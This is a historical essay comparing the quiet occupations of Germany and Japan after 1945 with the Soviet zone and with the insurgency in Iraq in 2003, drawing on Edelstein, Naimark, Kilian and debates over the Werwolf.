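In Japan, the most concrete danger was a Soviet occupation of Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for most of the occupation, wrote in his memoirs that if Soviet forces had entered Hokkaido, it would have become "another East Germany or North Korea". He thought the Japanese should be grateful to MacArthur for preventing this. Edelstein remarks in a footnote that the gratitude may have been unwarranted, since the evidence suggests that Stalin had abandoned Japan to the United States to concentrate on central and eastern Europe.

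But Stalin had first tried to get a share of Japan. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, describes a Soviet naval plan for a landing on 24 August 1945. Bombers would attack first, two regiments would land at five in the morning, and two infantry divisions would then take the northern half of Hokkaido. On 16 August Stalin asked President Truman to agree, calling his request a "modest wish".

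Truman refused two days later. In the version that reached Moscow, *Translation of Message from Harry S. Truman to Joseph Stalin* (1945), he let Soviet forces accept the Japanese surrender in the Kuril Islands, north of Hokkaido, but reserved all four main islands for MacArthur. Stalin replied, in a cable published by the University of Maryland, that he and his colleagues "did not expect such an answer". On 22 August he called off the landing.

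Radchenko thinks Stalin gave way because he wanted to keep cooperating with the Americans and protect the gains they had already granted him in the Far East, rather than because he feared the atomic bomb. Yoshida was therefore right that the danger was real, at least for a few days in August 1945, although it was Truman who refused the request. Edelstein's remark is more accurate for the period after 22 August.

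The messages between Truman and Stalin were secret, so they cannot have influenced what ordinary Japanese people thought. People did know that the Soviet Union had attacked Japan in August, and many families were waiting for soldiers in Soviet captivity, so they had grounds to prefer the Americans. But Yoshida was writing after the Cold War had divided Germany and Korea, and could see what Japan had escaped. The Spectator's *Eastern Adenauer*, a review of the 1961 English edition of his memoirs, notes that he respected MacArthur particularly for his stand against the Russians, while the civilian Americans found him difficult to work with.

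### Whose fear was it?

The Americans at first limited Japanese industry, but from 1947–48 they worked to rebuild Japan's economy as a defence against communism. Historians call this change the "reverse course". MacArthur also purged Communists in 1949 and 1950. The new policy made American governments more willing to stay and pay for the occupation, but Japan had already been quiet for two years when it began.

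The purge also suggests that many Japanese did not see the Soviet Union as the Americans did. Yoshida was a conservative who disliked several of the occupation's democratic reforms and wanted the Americans to leave, but he valued their protection. Japanese Communists and many trade unionists did not share his view, but they did not take up arms either, even in the first years, when they might have gained most from the confusion.

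Southern Korea, which the Americans occupied from 1945, shows that leaders' fears are not a reliable guide to whether a population will accept occupation. Edelstein writes that the Korean politicians whom the Americans supported shared the Americans' fear of the Soviet Union, partly sincerely and partly to keep American support. Most Koreans were more sceptical, and few parties thought that American occupation was the way to independence. The occupation met popular resistance. Koreans had just emerged from Japanese rule and wanted to govern themselves at once, so the threat from the north did not persuade them to accept another foreign government.

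### Different promises to Japan and Germany

Before Japan surrendered, the Allies told it the conditions for ending the occupation. The National Diet Library's *Potsdam Declaration* (1945), dated 26 July, stated that the Allies would occupy "points in Japanese territory" until they had removed the militarists and had convincing proof that Japan could no longer make war. They would withdraw once they had achieved their aims and the Japanese had freely established "a peacefully inclined and responsible government". They set no date, and they would judge for themselves whether Japan had met the conditions. They also said that Japanese soldiers could go home and that they did not intend to enslave the Japanese.

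One week later, at the end of the same conference, the Allies published their plans for Germany (German History in Documents and Images, *Excerpts from the Report on the Potsdam Conference*, 1945). They denied that they wanted to destroy or enslave the Germans, who could "in due course" take their place among free peoples. They planned to restore elected local councils as soon as military security allowed. But Germany would have no central government "for the time being", and the Allies set no conditions for withdrawal. The Americans had been equally vague in their April directive, where they wrote of preparing "an eventual reconstruction of German political life" (German History in Documents and Images, *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces*, 1945).

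The difference probably reflects bargaining power. Japan still had large armies that the Allies wanted to surrender without a battle, while Germany had already surrendered.

The withdrawal terms gave Japanese officials a reason to prevent attacks. An ambush of American soldiers would have been evidence that Japan was not yet "peacefully inclined", and could have prolonged the occupation. German officials had no such terms, and few Germans expected the Americans to leave soon, yet no insurgency formed there either. A promise to withdraw may have helped in Japan, but it cannot have been necessary for a quiet first year.

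### From local councils to sovereignty

In his speech at Stuttgart on 6 September 1946, Byrnes said that millions of Germans "should not be forced to live in doubt as to their fate". He wanted the heads of the state governments in all four zones to form a national council and draft a federal constitution. An elected convention would complete it, and the German people would vote on it.

He also said, "We are not withdrawing. We are staying here." Germans called it the "speech of hope", although he offered self-government rather than the departure of the troops. According to Time, the Americans would stay until they were satisfied that Germany had become a responsible democracy. The Allies had set a similar condition for Japan in 1945.

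The Soviet Union did not join Byrnes's plan, so the Germans in the western zones went ahead without the east. Delegates from their state parliaments drafted the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, and the state parliaments approved it without a popular vote. In Japan, lawyers on MacArthur's staff wrote a new constitution, which the Japanese parliament debated and adopted.

| Date | Power handed over | What the occupiers kept |
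|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | Elected councils in the smaller communities of the American zone | State and national government |
| April 1946 | Elected lower house in Japan | SCAP's right to overrule the government and bar politicians |
| November–December 1946 | Constitutions and elected parliaments in the three states of the American zone | Military government's final say |
| May 1947 | New constitution in force in Japan | SCAP's authority over the government |
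| May 1949 | Basic Law in western Germany | Control of foreign policy and disarmament |
| April 1952 | Sovereignty for Japan | Military bases by treaty, and control of Okinawa |
| May 1955 | Sovereignty for West Germany | Rights concerning Berlin and German unification |

Only the first two steps fell within the first year after the surrenders. Edelstein regards the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949 as a credible signal that the Americans would permit self-government, but it could not have influenced Germans in 1945. He dates the formal end of the occupation of Germany to 1952, when the Western powers signed an agreement to end it. But the agreement took effect only in 1955, because it depended on a plan for a European army that the French parliament rejected.

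### What made the promise believable

An occupier who promises to leave can change his mind, and the population usually cannot force him out. Edelstein thinks setting a deadline does little to solve this problem. People have no reason to believe a deadline that the occupier can break without consequences, and if they do believe it, his opponents can wait for him to go. A twelve-month limit on the foreign peacekeeping force in Bosnia in 1995 encouraged the former enemies to prepare for the next battle.

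He prefers a gradual transfer of power that depends on the population's cooperation. The Allies had done this in Italy from 1943, returning southern districts to Italian administration as the fighting moved north. In Germany and Japan they also handed over power in steps and without a timetable. Each step was evidence that they intended to restore self-government, because it gave local politicians offices, staff and voters, which made the power harder to take back.

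Elections convince an occupied population only if the occupier's preferred candidates can lose. Edelstein quotes a Marine colonel, Smedley Butler, who said of American-run elections in Haiti in 1918 that "our candidates always win". In one district the Marines found 400 people willing to vote for their candidate, announced the opening of the polls five minutes in advance, and closed them when the 400 had voted. In Japan the Americans barred Ichiro Hatoyama from office after his party won the most seats in 1946, but they still let the party form a government under Yoshida.

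Pressure from American voters also made it easier to believe that the occupation would end. According to Shuster and Shimodaira, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried before the war was over that Americans were tired enough of fighting to accept a conditional surrender from Japan. By Goldstein's figures, the American force in Japan shrank by more than half between November 1945 and the middle of 1946, so the Japanese could see soldiers leaving. The cost of the occupation was a weaker reason to expect the Americans to leave, because the Japanese government paid much of it.

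Rivalry with the Soviet Union made broken promises more damaging to the Western governments. Once both sides were competing for German support, Moscow could have used a broken promise as an argument against the West. Byrnes acknowledged this when he said that the world would judge the Allies by their performance in Germany rather than their promises. But the same rivalry gave the Americans a stronger reason to keep their army there.

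Sharing the occupation among four powers did not make the promises to Germany more reliable. Edelstein thinks a joint occupation can reassure people, since several countries are unlikely to build an empire together, but only if the occupiers agree on their goals. In September 1946, The Spectator (1946) complained that the Potsdam terms on treating Germany as a single economic unit, which Stalin and others had signed, "have not been honoured".

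Many Germans may have worried more that the Americans would leave too soon than that they would stay too long. Byrnes reminded his listeners that the United States had lost interest in Europe after the First World War and promised not to repeat the mistake. A firm promise of withdrawal would have alarmed anyone who feared the Soviet army. It is therefore hard to combine fear of the Soviet Union and confidence in an American departure as explanations, unless "departure" means the end of foreign government rather than the withdrawal of foreign troops.

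Both countries regained self-government while American soldiers stayed. The Japanese peace treaty came into force on 28 April 1952, according to Fandom's *Surrender of Japan*. But a security treaty signed the same day as the peace treaty let the Americans keep their bases. In West Germany they remained as allies in NATO, the Western military alliance. Many Japanese objected to the bases, and in 1960 huge crowds demonstrated against a new version of the security treaty. They directed most of their anger at their own prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, who resigned.

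## The Soviet zone of Germany

Germans in the Soviet zone had lost the same war and were subject to the same surrender as those in the west, but their occupier was harsher. The Soviet Union took factories out of its zone instead of shipping food in, and its secret police made many thousands of people disappear. If aid, mild treatment or the prospect of self-rule had kept western Germans from taking up arms, an insurgency should have formed in the Soviet zone, but none did.

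### Reparations and broken promises

Marshal Georgi Zhukov, whose troops had taken Berlin, became head of the Soviet Military Administration in June 1945. It governed the zone until October 1949, when the German Democratic Republic (East Germany) took over. Norman Naimark's *Revolution and Counterrevolution in the Soviet Occupied Zone of Germany, 1945-46* (1991) describes an administration with little control over other Soviet bodies in the zone. The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, ran its own offices. A reparations committee supervised more than 70,000 officials, and the military administration had to defer to them. Dismantling teams took factories apart for shipment to the Soviet Union.

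Several times Vasily Sokolovsky, who succeeded Zhukov, assured Wilhelm Pieck, the head of the German Communist Party, that a particular factory was safe, then had to take the promise back because the decision was not his. A Soviet officer driving through Berlin with the young German communist Wolfgang Leonhard pointed to a residential district and said that the enemy lived there. When Leonhard asked whether he meant the Nazis, the officer said he meant something worse, "our own reparations gang".

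Edelstein's argument about credible promises does not fit the Soviet occupation well. The Soviet Union had signed the Potsdam terms, which offered the Germans eventual self-government. Naimark (1994), in *To Know Everything and to Report Everything Worth Knowing*, sees no reason to doubt that its early statements in favour of a united Germany were sincere. But he also thinks the police force it was building at the same time suggests that it planned permanent control. Ordinary Germans had little reason to rely on a vague promise about the whole country when Pieck could not rely on a marshal's word about one factory.

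Soviet soldiers raped German women on a huge scale, above all in the spring and summer of 1945. No reliable total exists, because many victims never reported the crime. German communists' complaints about the soldiers' behaviour infuriated Walter Ulbricht, the most powerful of the party leaders who had returned from exile in Moscow. Naimark warns against treating the occupation as nothing but rape and plunder. Soldiers and civilians mixed widely in the first two years, and he finds it astonishing that they got along as well as they did after what Germans had done in the Soviet Union. Although a great many families had a motive for revenge, it did not produce a guerrilla movement.

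### New owners and new policemen

In September 1945 the Soviet authorities began to expropriate large landowners and divide their estates among small farmers. A referendum in Saxony in June 1946 led to the expropriation of industry there, and the rest of the zone followed. Some local commandants went further than headquarters wanted and frightened business owners into fleeing for their lives. Naimark argues that in doing so the occupiers destroyed the social basis for a counterrevolution. Pieck welcomed the result, telling a Soviet officer that the war criminals, active Nazis, big landowners and capitalists had fled west "to their class brothers".

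The occupiers also suppressed independent groups on the left. As the Nazi state collapsed, communists, Social Democrats and others had formed antifascist committees, which took over town halls and reopened services. A few communist groups asked the Soviet commandants for weapons to start a revolution. The occupiers, with Ulbricht's help, dissolved at least 200 committees because they could not control them. Germans held office in the zone from the first months, but the occupiers chose them. On 10 June 1945 the Soviets became the first of the Allies to permit political parties, but they required the parties to register so that they could watch everyone who wanted to take part in politics. In spring 1946 they pushed the Social Democrats in the zone into a merger with the communists.

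According to Naimark, the Soviet authorities considered no administrative task in May 1945 more important than reorganizing the German police. Neither they nor Ulbricht looked closely at the recruits. Communists such as Erich Mielke, who later ran East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, took important posts. The ranks below them included army veterans, Nazis and significant numbers of former SS and SA men. German communists later complained that "hundreds of fascists, criminals and unworthy elements" had joined. The Allies had expected men with this background to lead a guerrilla war, but some were now earning a living as police under Soviet command. In the first months the police were disorganized and often corrupt, so they would not have been much use against a determined underground.

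### The Werwolf arrests

On 18 April 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the NKVD, issued an order listing the kinds of people to arrest behind the front. They included active Nazi Party members, Gestapo staff, local officials, newspaper editors and anyone the Germans had left behind to carry out sabotage. The order also required the NKVD to kill people guilty of terrorist acts at the scene of the crime. The text appears in a study by Achim Kilian, a former prisoner, in *Die Häftlinge in den sowjetischen Speziallagern der Jahre 1945-1950*.

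The NKVD held most of these people in special camps, some on the sites of Nazi concentration camps such as Buchenwald and Sachsenhausen. According to the Buchenwald Memorial, the NKVD later also arrested people who had expressed hostility to the occupiers or had been denounced. It held many prisoners without charge or trial and did not tell their families where they were.

Many of the younger prisoners were there as supposed members of the SS's Werwolf organization. Soviet officials reported the following numbers to their superiors:

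| Date | Official | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 1945 | Ivan Serov, Beria's deputy | More than 600 alleged members arrested, mostly aged 15 to 17 |
| October 1945 | Beria, to Stalin | 359 groups "liquidated", including 92 in Saxony with 1,192 members |
| August 1946 | Sergei Kruglov, interior minister | 332 "terrorist diversion groups and underground organizations" uncovered and "liquidated" |

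Serov's own report is good evidence that most of the boys had done nothing. He mentioned that Soviet units had come under fire from woods, but wrote that most of those arrested had taken no part in any action. He explained that they had been waiting for the right moment and recruiting new members in the meantime. By this reasoning, a boy's failure to attack anyone could not count in his favour. His explanation came from interrogations, in which the NKVD put prisoners under psychological and often physical pressure.

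Kilian writes that the NKVD suspected so many people partly because its officers knew how dangerous young Soviet partisans had been to the Germans and expected the same from German youths. He adds that in June 1945 two German communist leaders, Anton Ackermann and Gustav Sobottka, reported in Moscow that the active part of the Werwolf consisted mostly of 18- to 20-year-olds. Informers also supplied names. The Americans released Kilian, a former soldier, from captivity in June 1945. In July an informer denounced him without cause, and the NKVD arrested him under the category "Werwolf" and held him for more than three years. The historian Richard Bessel thinks the NKVD really believed the Werwolf existed, but that the Soviet authorities also used unfounded suspicions as a pretext to tighten police control and obtain forced labour.

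The arrest figures are therefore poor evidence of how many people resisted. Some people did resist, and Biddiscombe finds that by 1946–47 veterans of the SS, the SA and the Hitler Youth had built organized groups in all four zones, including the Soviet zone. But General Nikolai Berzarin, the Soviet commandant of Berlin, whose death is the best-known killing attributed to the Werwolf there, died in a motorcycle accident in June 1945.

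### What happened to the prisoners

The last three special camps, at Sachsenhausen, Buchenwald and Bautzen, closed in 1950. That April, Colonel Sokolov, head of the camp department, accounted for the 122,671 Germans it had registered since May 1945. The table combines some of the categories in his report, which Kilian reproduces.

| Outcome | Germans |
|---|---|
| Released | 45,262 |
| Died in the camps | 42,889 |
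| Handed to the East German interior ministry | 14,202 |
| Sent to the Soviet Union or to prisoner-of-war camps | 13,378 |
| Handed to Soviet tribunals or state security | 6,072 |
| Shot | 756 |
| Escaped | 112 |

These are minimum figures. Soviet officials estimated in 1947 that they had failed to register at least 16,000 prisoners, and Sokolov's total leaves out most of the people the NKVD seized east of the Oder before the German surrender. Most of the dead in the camps died of hunger and disease. At the end of 1946 the Soviet government wanted 27,500 prisoners from the zone for its coal industry, but officials could find only 4,579 in the camps and prisons who were fit to work.

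One common estimate is that the NKVD held about 10,000 youths in the special camps and that half of them never returned. By Sokolov's count, 35 per cent of all registered Germans died in the camps. About two-thirds of the male prisoners were 45 or older, so the youths would have had to die at a higher rate than much older prisoners. The estimate could be right if it also counts boys who died in Soviet labour camps, but it is probably too high.

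The NKVD also arrested people who had good reason to support the occupation. Otto Gehler, a communist, had spent most of the Nazi years in prisons and concentration camps. The Soviet authorities made him mayor of Aschersleben, but in October 1945 the NKVD arrested him as an alleged Gestapo agent, and he was not freed until 1952. Such arrests frighten people but deter resistance poorly, because someone who stays out of trouble may be arrested anyway. In other wars such arbitrary punishment has driven people to join guerrillas, but it did not do so in the Soviet zone.

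### Leaving for the West

A German who could not bear Soviet rule could move to another part of Germany. Hundreds of thousands left the zone before 1949. Roughly three million more left East Germany, which had about 18 million people, between 1949 and August 1961, when it began building the Berlin Wall. The boundary with the western zones was easy to cross in the early years. East Germany closed it in 1952, but people could still take a train from East to West Berlin.

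Landowners, Nazi officials and others with the most to fear from the Soviet authorities had the strongest reason to leave first, and an underground would have needed many of them as leaders. Not all of them got away. When the Americans withdrew from the Mansfeld mining district in the summer of 1945 and the Soviet army took over, local communists sometimes used force to stop Nazis from leaving, according to Naimark.

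Flight also gave everyone else a far less dangerous alternative to fighting. Refugees lost their homes and often their savings, but they arrived in a place where people spoke their language, and from 1949 they were citizens of West Germany. The Poles and Ukrainians who fought Soviet rule had no such country to go to.

### The uprising of June 1953

Most people stayed, and many of them were angry. On 16 June 1953 building workers in East Berlin stopped work because the government had ordered them to produce more for the same pay. By the next day strikes and demonstrations had spread to several hundred towns. The demonstrators also demanded free elections and the release of political prisoners, and in some places they stormed prisons and party offices. The Soviet command declared martial law and sent in tanks. Dozens of people died, and strikes went on in some factories for weeks.

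By 1953 East Germany had its own government, though Soviet troops remained. The uprising that year is strong evidence that eight years of quiet had not meant consent. Like the Ruhr miners in 1947, the workers already had meeting places and people they trusted in their factories, but many of them also wanted a different government, which the miners had not. Yet when the tanks came, the workers did not go into hiding and start a guerrilla war. Very few had weapons, and no foreign government was offering them any.

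The Soviet tanks used against the 1953 uprising may have convinced East Germans that open revolt was hopeless as long as Soviet troops stayed. They cannot explain why there was no insurgency before 1953, though Soviet troops were already in the country.

### What the Soviet zone rules out

Germans in the Soviet zone did not start a guerrilla war either, although Moscow kept the zone out of the Marshall Plan, Soviet police arrested people arbitrarily, and Moscow's promises were hard to believe. Aid, mild rule and a credible promise of self-government may have made western Germans more content, but these conditions cannot have been necessary to prevent an insurgency.

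People in all four zones had been through the same total defeat, and the High Command's surrender order bound soldiers everywhere. Potential resisters were also isolated, because no government was willing to arm Nazi guerrillas and a fighter who escaped from one zone would only have reached another Allied army. Isolation alone cannot explain the lack of resistance, since the Polish and Ukrainian fighters had little outside help either.

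The open border explains the quiet of the early 1950s well, because opponents who might have fought left instead. It is a weaker explanation for 1945 and 1946, when an insurgency would have had to organize. In those years more Germans were arriving in the zone than leaving it, because millions of refugees and expellees were coming from the lost eastern provinces. These people had lost the most, and for many of them Soviet rule was the direct cause.

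Another reply is that Germans stayed quiet for different reasons, repression in the east and consent in the west. If so, aid and mild rule may still have mattered in the American zone, and the Soviet zone shows only that a brutal enough occupier could manage without them.

By the end of 1945 the Americans were holding more than 100,000 civilians, close to the number the NKVD registered in its camps in the Soviet zone over five years. Both occupiers had locked up many of the people most likely to organize an underground, but far more of the NKVD's prisoners died.

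Poland is a better test of whether repression could stop resistance, because the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, worked there too. Kilian describes its campaign of 1944–45 against the Home Army, Poland's wartime underground, as a regular war. Serov was among the officers who reported on it, and their reports dealt with killings on the spot about as often as with arrests. The resistance still continued for years, so repression was not enough to stop people who, unlike the Germans, already had an underground organization.

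For a time, one part of Germany had no occupier to repress anyone. In mid-April 1945 American troops briefly entered the western Erzgebirge, a mountain district on the Czech border with more than 300,000 people, and then withdrew. The Soviet army did not arrive until 11 June, for reasons that Naimark says are still unclear. Some Nazi and SS groups kept operating in the mountains after the surrender, but antifascist committees took over the towns. At Schwarzenberg, twelve armed workers drove out the Nazi mayor. Near Stollberg, miners had the two largest pits running again by 10 May.

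The district had no foreign soldiers to attack, so events there cannot show how its people would have treated an occupier. But the Nazis there had nearly two months, wooded mountains to hide in and no Allied police to stop them, and they did not manage to hold a single large town.

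## The use of 1945 in planning the occupation of Iraq

An American-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and captured Baghdad in about three weeks. Like the Allies in Germany and Japan, it intended to replace the government and then leave. Supporters of the invasion cited the two earlier occupations as proof that a defeated dictatorship could become a democracy. When Iraqis began killing American soldiers, officials cited Germany again to argue that such attacks were to be expected and would pass.

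### How many soldiers?

On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that Iraq would probably need "several hundred thousand soldiers" after the war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Huge Postwar Force Seen* (2003), he thought ethnic tensions would make a large force necessary. Outside analysts had expected far fewer. One of them, Steven Kosiak, thought 150,000 might stay for six months and between 20,000 and 90,000 over five years. The Army had 293,000 soldiers it could send abroad, so by Shinseki's estimate Iraq might take most of them unless allies helped.

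The next day President George W. Bush recalled in a speech that many people had once thought the Japanese and Germans incapable of democracy. He also said that the United States had left constitutions and parliaments behind in those countries, not occupying armies. The United States had occupied Japan for almost seven years and western Germany for ten, and its soldiers had never left either country.

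On 27 February Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told the House Budget Committee (2003) that estimates like Shinseki's were "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than defeating Saddam Hussein's army. He said that northern Iraq had been reasonably stable for 12 years without American ground forces. He also said that Iraq, unlike Bosnia, had no record of ethnic militias fighting one another, because Saddam's Baath Party regime had killed people of every group. He expected other countries to send troops and Iraqis to provide much of the manpower, including army units "purged of their Baathist leadership".

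Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, also rejected the estimate. Pentagon officials put the need at about 100,000 American troops and tens of thousands of allied troops, according to *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size* (Schmitt, 2003). Shinseki, who had commanded the peacekeeping force in Bosnia, stood by his figure.

Wolfowitz took his precedents from the Balkans and northern Iraq. Japan would have been a counterexample to his first argument, because the United States sent more than 350,000 troops to occupy a country whose main islands it had not had to invade. But Japan only partly supports Shinseki's position. After the first months the American force there never exceeded 150,000, about the number of Americans in Iraq in August 2003, though Japan had nearly three times as many people as Iraq. MacArthur needed so few because Japanese ministries and police were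 still working. The number of soldiers an occupier needs depends heavily on how much of the old state survives, and Wolfowitz assumed in his low estimate that a good part of Iraq's army would survive.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, a Pentagon war game in 1999 had also indicated a need for hundreds of thousands of troops, but the United States assigned 148,000. The Army's official history later concluded that the forces were large enough to destroy the regime but not to replace it with the kind of state Washington wanted.

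### The two orders of May 2003

Paul Bremer arrived in Baghdad in May 2003 to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. On 16 May he issued Order No. 1, which barred the Baath Party's top four ranks from public employment and removed ordinary members from upper management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Order No. 2, a week later, dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. Several hundred thousand men lost their jobs with only a vague promise of a final payment. The authority presumed that colonels and higher-ranking officers were senior Baathists and refused to pay them anything. It began paying stipends to most former soldiers that summer, after weeks of protests.

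The first order's name, "de-Baathification", came from denazification, but the order more closely resembled the Japanese purge because it applied to most people because of their rank rather than their conduct. The comparison with 1945 weakens the common view that the dismissals caused the insurgency, since the men who lost their posts in Germany and Japan did not start one.

In Germany, the Allies had detained millions of soldiers and many Nazi officials. The Americans did not attempt this in Iraq, where officers and party officials kept their freedom, their contacts and often their weapons. Looters emptied many arms depots that the coalition had too few soldiers to guard. In Japan, soldiers had handed in their rifles to their own officers before going home.

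Bremer defended the second order by arguing that there was no army left to dissolve. Most soldiers had gone home during the invasion, and looters had stripped the barracks. He also argued that Shia Arabs and Kurds would not have accepted the return of an army whose senior officers were mostly Sunni Arabs. The units' collapse was not his decision. But the Americans could have called the men back, or at least paid and registered them from the start, and Wolfowitz's testimony shows that in February they still expected to use Iraqi units.

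The second order could have been a cause of the insurgency, since most of the attacks came after it. But the timing is weak evidence that it was, because the order came only six weeks after the regime fell, and an underground would have needed some time to form anyway.

### The Werwolf speeches

On 25 August 2003 Rumsfeld and Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, spoke to the Veterans of Foreign Wars in San Antonio. Democracy Now!'s *Bush Administrations Launches New PR Campaign Over Iraq* (2003), citing the Washington Post, described the speeches as part of an effort to answer criticism of the occupation. By then more Americans had died in Iraq after major combat ended than during the invasion.

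Condoleezza Rice told the Veterans of Foreign Wars that the years from 1945 to 1947 had been especially hard in Germany (*National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice Remarks to Veterans of Foreign Wars*, 2003). She said that SS officers called "werewolves" had attacked Allied soldiers and the Germans who cooperated with them, "much like today's Baathist and Fedayeen remnants". The Fedayeen were a militia loyal to Saddam. Rumsfeld said that Nazi diehards had assassinated mayors, used children as snipers and blown up police stations. He called the Iraqi guerrillas "dead-enders", according to Badger (2003), who covered the speeches for the Associated Press.

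Daniel Benjamin, who worked on President Clinton's National Security Council, replied in Slate four days later that the comparison was "a farrago of fiction and a few meager facts". The mayor of Aachen, Rumsfeld's main example, had died in March 1945, while Germany was still at war. Benjamin cited the historian Antony Beevor, who found that Werwolf bunkers held supplies for only 10 to 15 days and that the Hitler Youth members the Allies captured were frightened boys. Many had slipped home instead of carrying out their missions. In the American zone, displaced people committed much of the crime.

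Rice had asked for patience because only 117 days had passed since the end of major combat in Iraq. Benjamin's best evidence, from Ziemke's Army history, covers almost the same length of time in Germany. An officer in Hesse investigated rumours that Germans were attacking and castrating American soldiers, and reported that there had been no attacks in four months of occupation.

James Carafano, a historian at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, defended the two speeches in *A Phony "Phony History"* (2003). He objected that Benjamin had relied on books that contain little about the Werwolf and had ignored Biddiscombe's, which documents real attacks. Benjamin had also repeated the RAND count of no American combat deaths after the surrender, but Carafano cited a survey by the US Army Center of Military History that found at least 39 in the first months of the occupation.

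Carafano gives no dates for these deaths, and some may have come before the surrender, because American troops had occupied German towns since the autumn of 1944. But if the survey is right, the often-quoted figure of zero may be wrong. Even so, 39 deaths would do little to support Rice and Rumsfeld. The United States had 1.6 million soldiers in Germany on the day of victory, so this was roughly one death for every 40,000 men. Carafano also writes that the threat fell greatly within a few months, whereas attacks in Iraq became more frequent and more deadly.

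Carafano also thought that a better organized Werwolf might have caused as much trouble as the Iraqi guerrillas. That is possible, but it does not explain why German resistance stayed disorganized when Iraqi resistance did not. Rice left out another part of the German precedent when she told the veterans that she did not mean American forces would have to stay in Iraq as they had in Europe.

### Iraq and 1945 compared

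| Condition | Germany and Japan, 1945 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | High commands surrendered all forces, and the emperor told his people to accept it | Nobody surrendered for the government; Saddam hid until December |
| Army | Allied prisoners in Germany; in Japan, sent home by its own officers | Went home during the invasion, often with weapons |
| Officials of the old regime | Many dismissed; in Germany, many interned | Many dismissed, most still free |
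| Borders | Allied armies on every side of Germany; sea around Japan | Long land borders that foreign fighters crossed |
| Population | No rival armed communities | Sunni Arabs, Shia Arabs and Kurds with competing parties and militias |
| Outside threat | The Soviet Union, which many Germans feared from the start | No enemy that most Iraqis and Americans both feared |

Iraq in 2003 was close to what Eisenhower had feared in March 1945, an enemy that never surrendered as a nation. Saddam's recorded messages urged Iraqis to fight on, so men who wanted to resist could still claim to be obeying their president.

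A surrender would have removed that claim only for those who accepted Saddam's authority. Attacks continued after American soldiers captured him in December 2003. The following April the militia of Muqtada al-Sadr, a Shia cleric whose father had died under Saddam's regime, rose against the coalition. Sadr's followers would have ignored an order from Saddam, as would the foreign fighters who were entering the country in large numbers by August 2003. No one in Iraq had the position of the Japanese emperor, who could end nearly all resistance because everyone with weapons recognized his authority.

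The divisions Shinseki had warned about became more important as the occupation went on. Wolfowitz had told the committee that nobody could know what ethnic strife might appear, but he still took the lack of past militia wars as a sign that Iraq might need far fewer peacekeepers than the Balkans. This inference proved wrong. He was right about the north, which remained much the quietest part of the country, but he treated it as a preview of the whole country when its circumstances were exceptional. The Kurds there had governed themselves since 1991, had their own armed forces and had relied on American aircraft to keep Saddam out. They therefore had a working administration and a shared enemy, which the rest of Iraq lacked.

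In 2004, Edelstein thought the occupation was heading for failure. Iraqis had never been as convinced as Germans and Japanese that they needed foreign help to rebuild. Iran was a possible outside threat, but the main dangers were internal. Many Iraqis also doubted that the United States would hand power to a government that put Iraqi interests ahead of American ones.

Wolfowitz had seen part of this difficulty before the war. He told the committee that Iraqis wanted to know that the Americans would not abandon them and that they were coming "as liberators and not as occupiers". A large force would reassure Iraqis that they would not be abandoned, but it would also make them worry that the Americans were occupiers. He proposed staying as long as necessary and leaving as soon as possible, which gave Iraqis no way to judge whether the Americans were keeping their word. The coalition formally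 returned sovereignty on 28 June 2004, but about 150,000 foreign troops remained, and Edelstein considered the occupation ongoing in practice.

### Circumstance and decision

Edelstein thinks that the common comparison with Germany and Japan gives too little weight to the Soviet threat, and that occupiers cannot create such a threat where none exists. He therefore attributes success largely to circumstances, but thinks occupiers can improve their chances through how they fight the war, prepare for the occupation and hand over power. During the Second World War the United States ran schools at Yale, the University of Virginia and elsewhere, where future occupation officials studied the language, history and culture of Germany or Japan. Some of them still complained later of inadequate training. On the poor preparation in Iraq, Edelstein cites Fallows's *Blind into Baghdad* (2004), a magazine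 article that a congressman had put into the Congressional Record to explain the chaos there.

The Americans decided how many troops to send, whether to guard the arms depots, and what to do with the Iraqi army and the Baath Party, though they could not have changed Iraq's neighbours or its religious and ethnic divisions. These decisions worsened one another's effects. The Pentagon could justify a small force as long as it expected Iraqi units to help keep order. Once Bremer dissolved the army, the coalition needed more foreign soldiers for this, but Washington did not send them. In August Rumsfeld said his regional commander had not asked for more.

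Keeping the army would probably have meant fewer trained recruits for the insurgency and more people to guard weapons and borders. It would not have made Sadr's followers or the foreign fighters accept the occupation, and an army under its old commanders might have provoked Shia and Kurdish resistance of its own. Dissolving the army therefore explains why the insurgency became so large better than it explains why one began.

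### Gaza

The comparison returned during the war in Gaza, when the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wrote in the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that peace would require deradicalizing Palestinian society and cited Germany and Japan after 1945 as successes. In Germany, the few armed attacks died out while about half of those polled in the American zone still thought well of National Socialism as an idea, so the German case does not show that people must give up an ideology before they stop fighting.

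## Which conditions separate the quiet occupations from the violent ones

Western Germany, the Soviet zone and Japan stayed quiet after 1945. A few Japanese holdouts overseas fought or hid for years, and Iraq had an insurgency within months of the invasion. The table compares these five cases on the main explanations for quiet, based on conditions in the first year, when an armed movement would have had to form.

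| Condition in the first year | Western Germany | Soviet zone | Japan | Holdouts overseas | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing defeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, of their own units | Of the army, not the country |
| Order to stop that fighters accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons and trained men under control | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Many foreign soldiers for the population | Yes | Yes | No | Varied | No |
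| Aid from the occupier | Some food | Little, and the occupier took factories | Some food | None | Some |
| Enemy shared with the occupier | For many Germans | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Believable promise of self-rule | No | No | Partly | No | Doubtful |
| Armed resistance | Scattered attacks | Scattered attacks | Almost none | Small groups, some of which killed | Insurgency |

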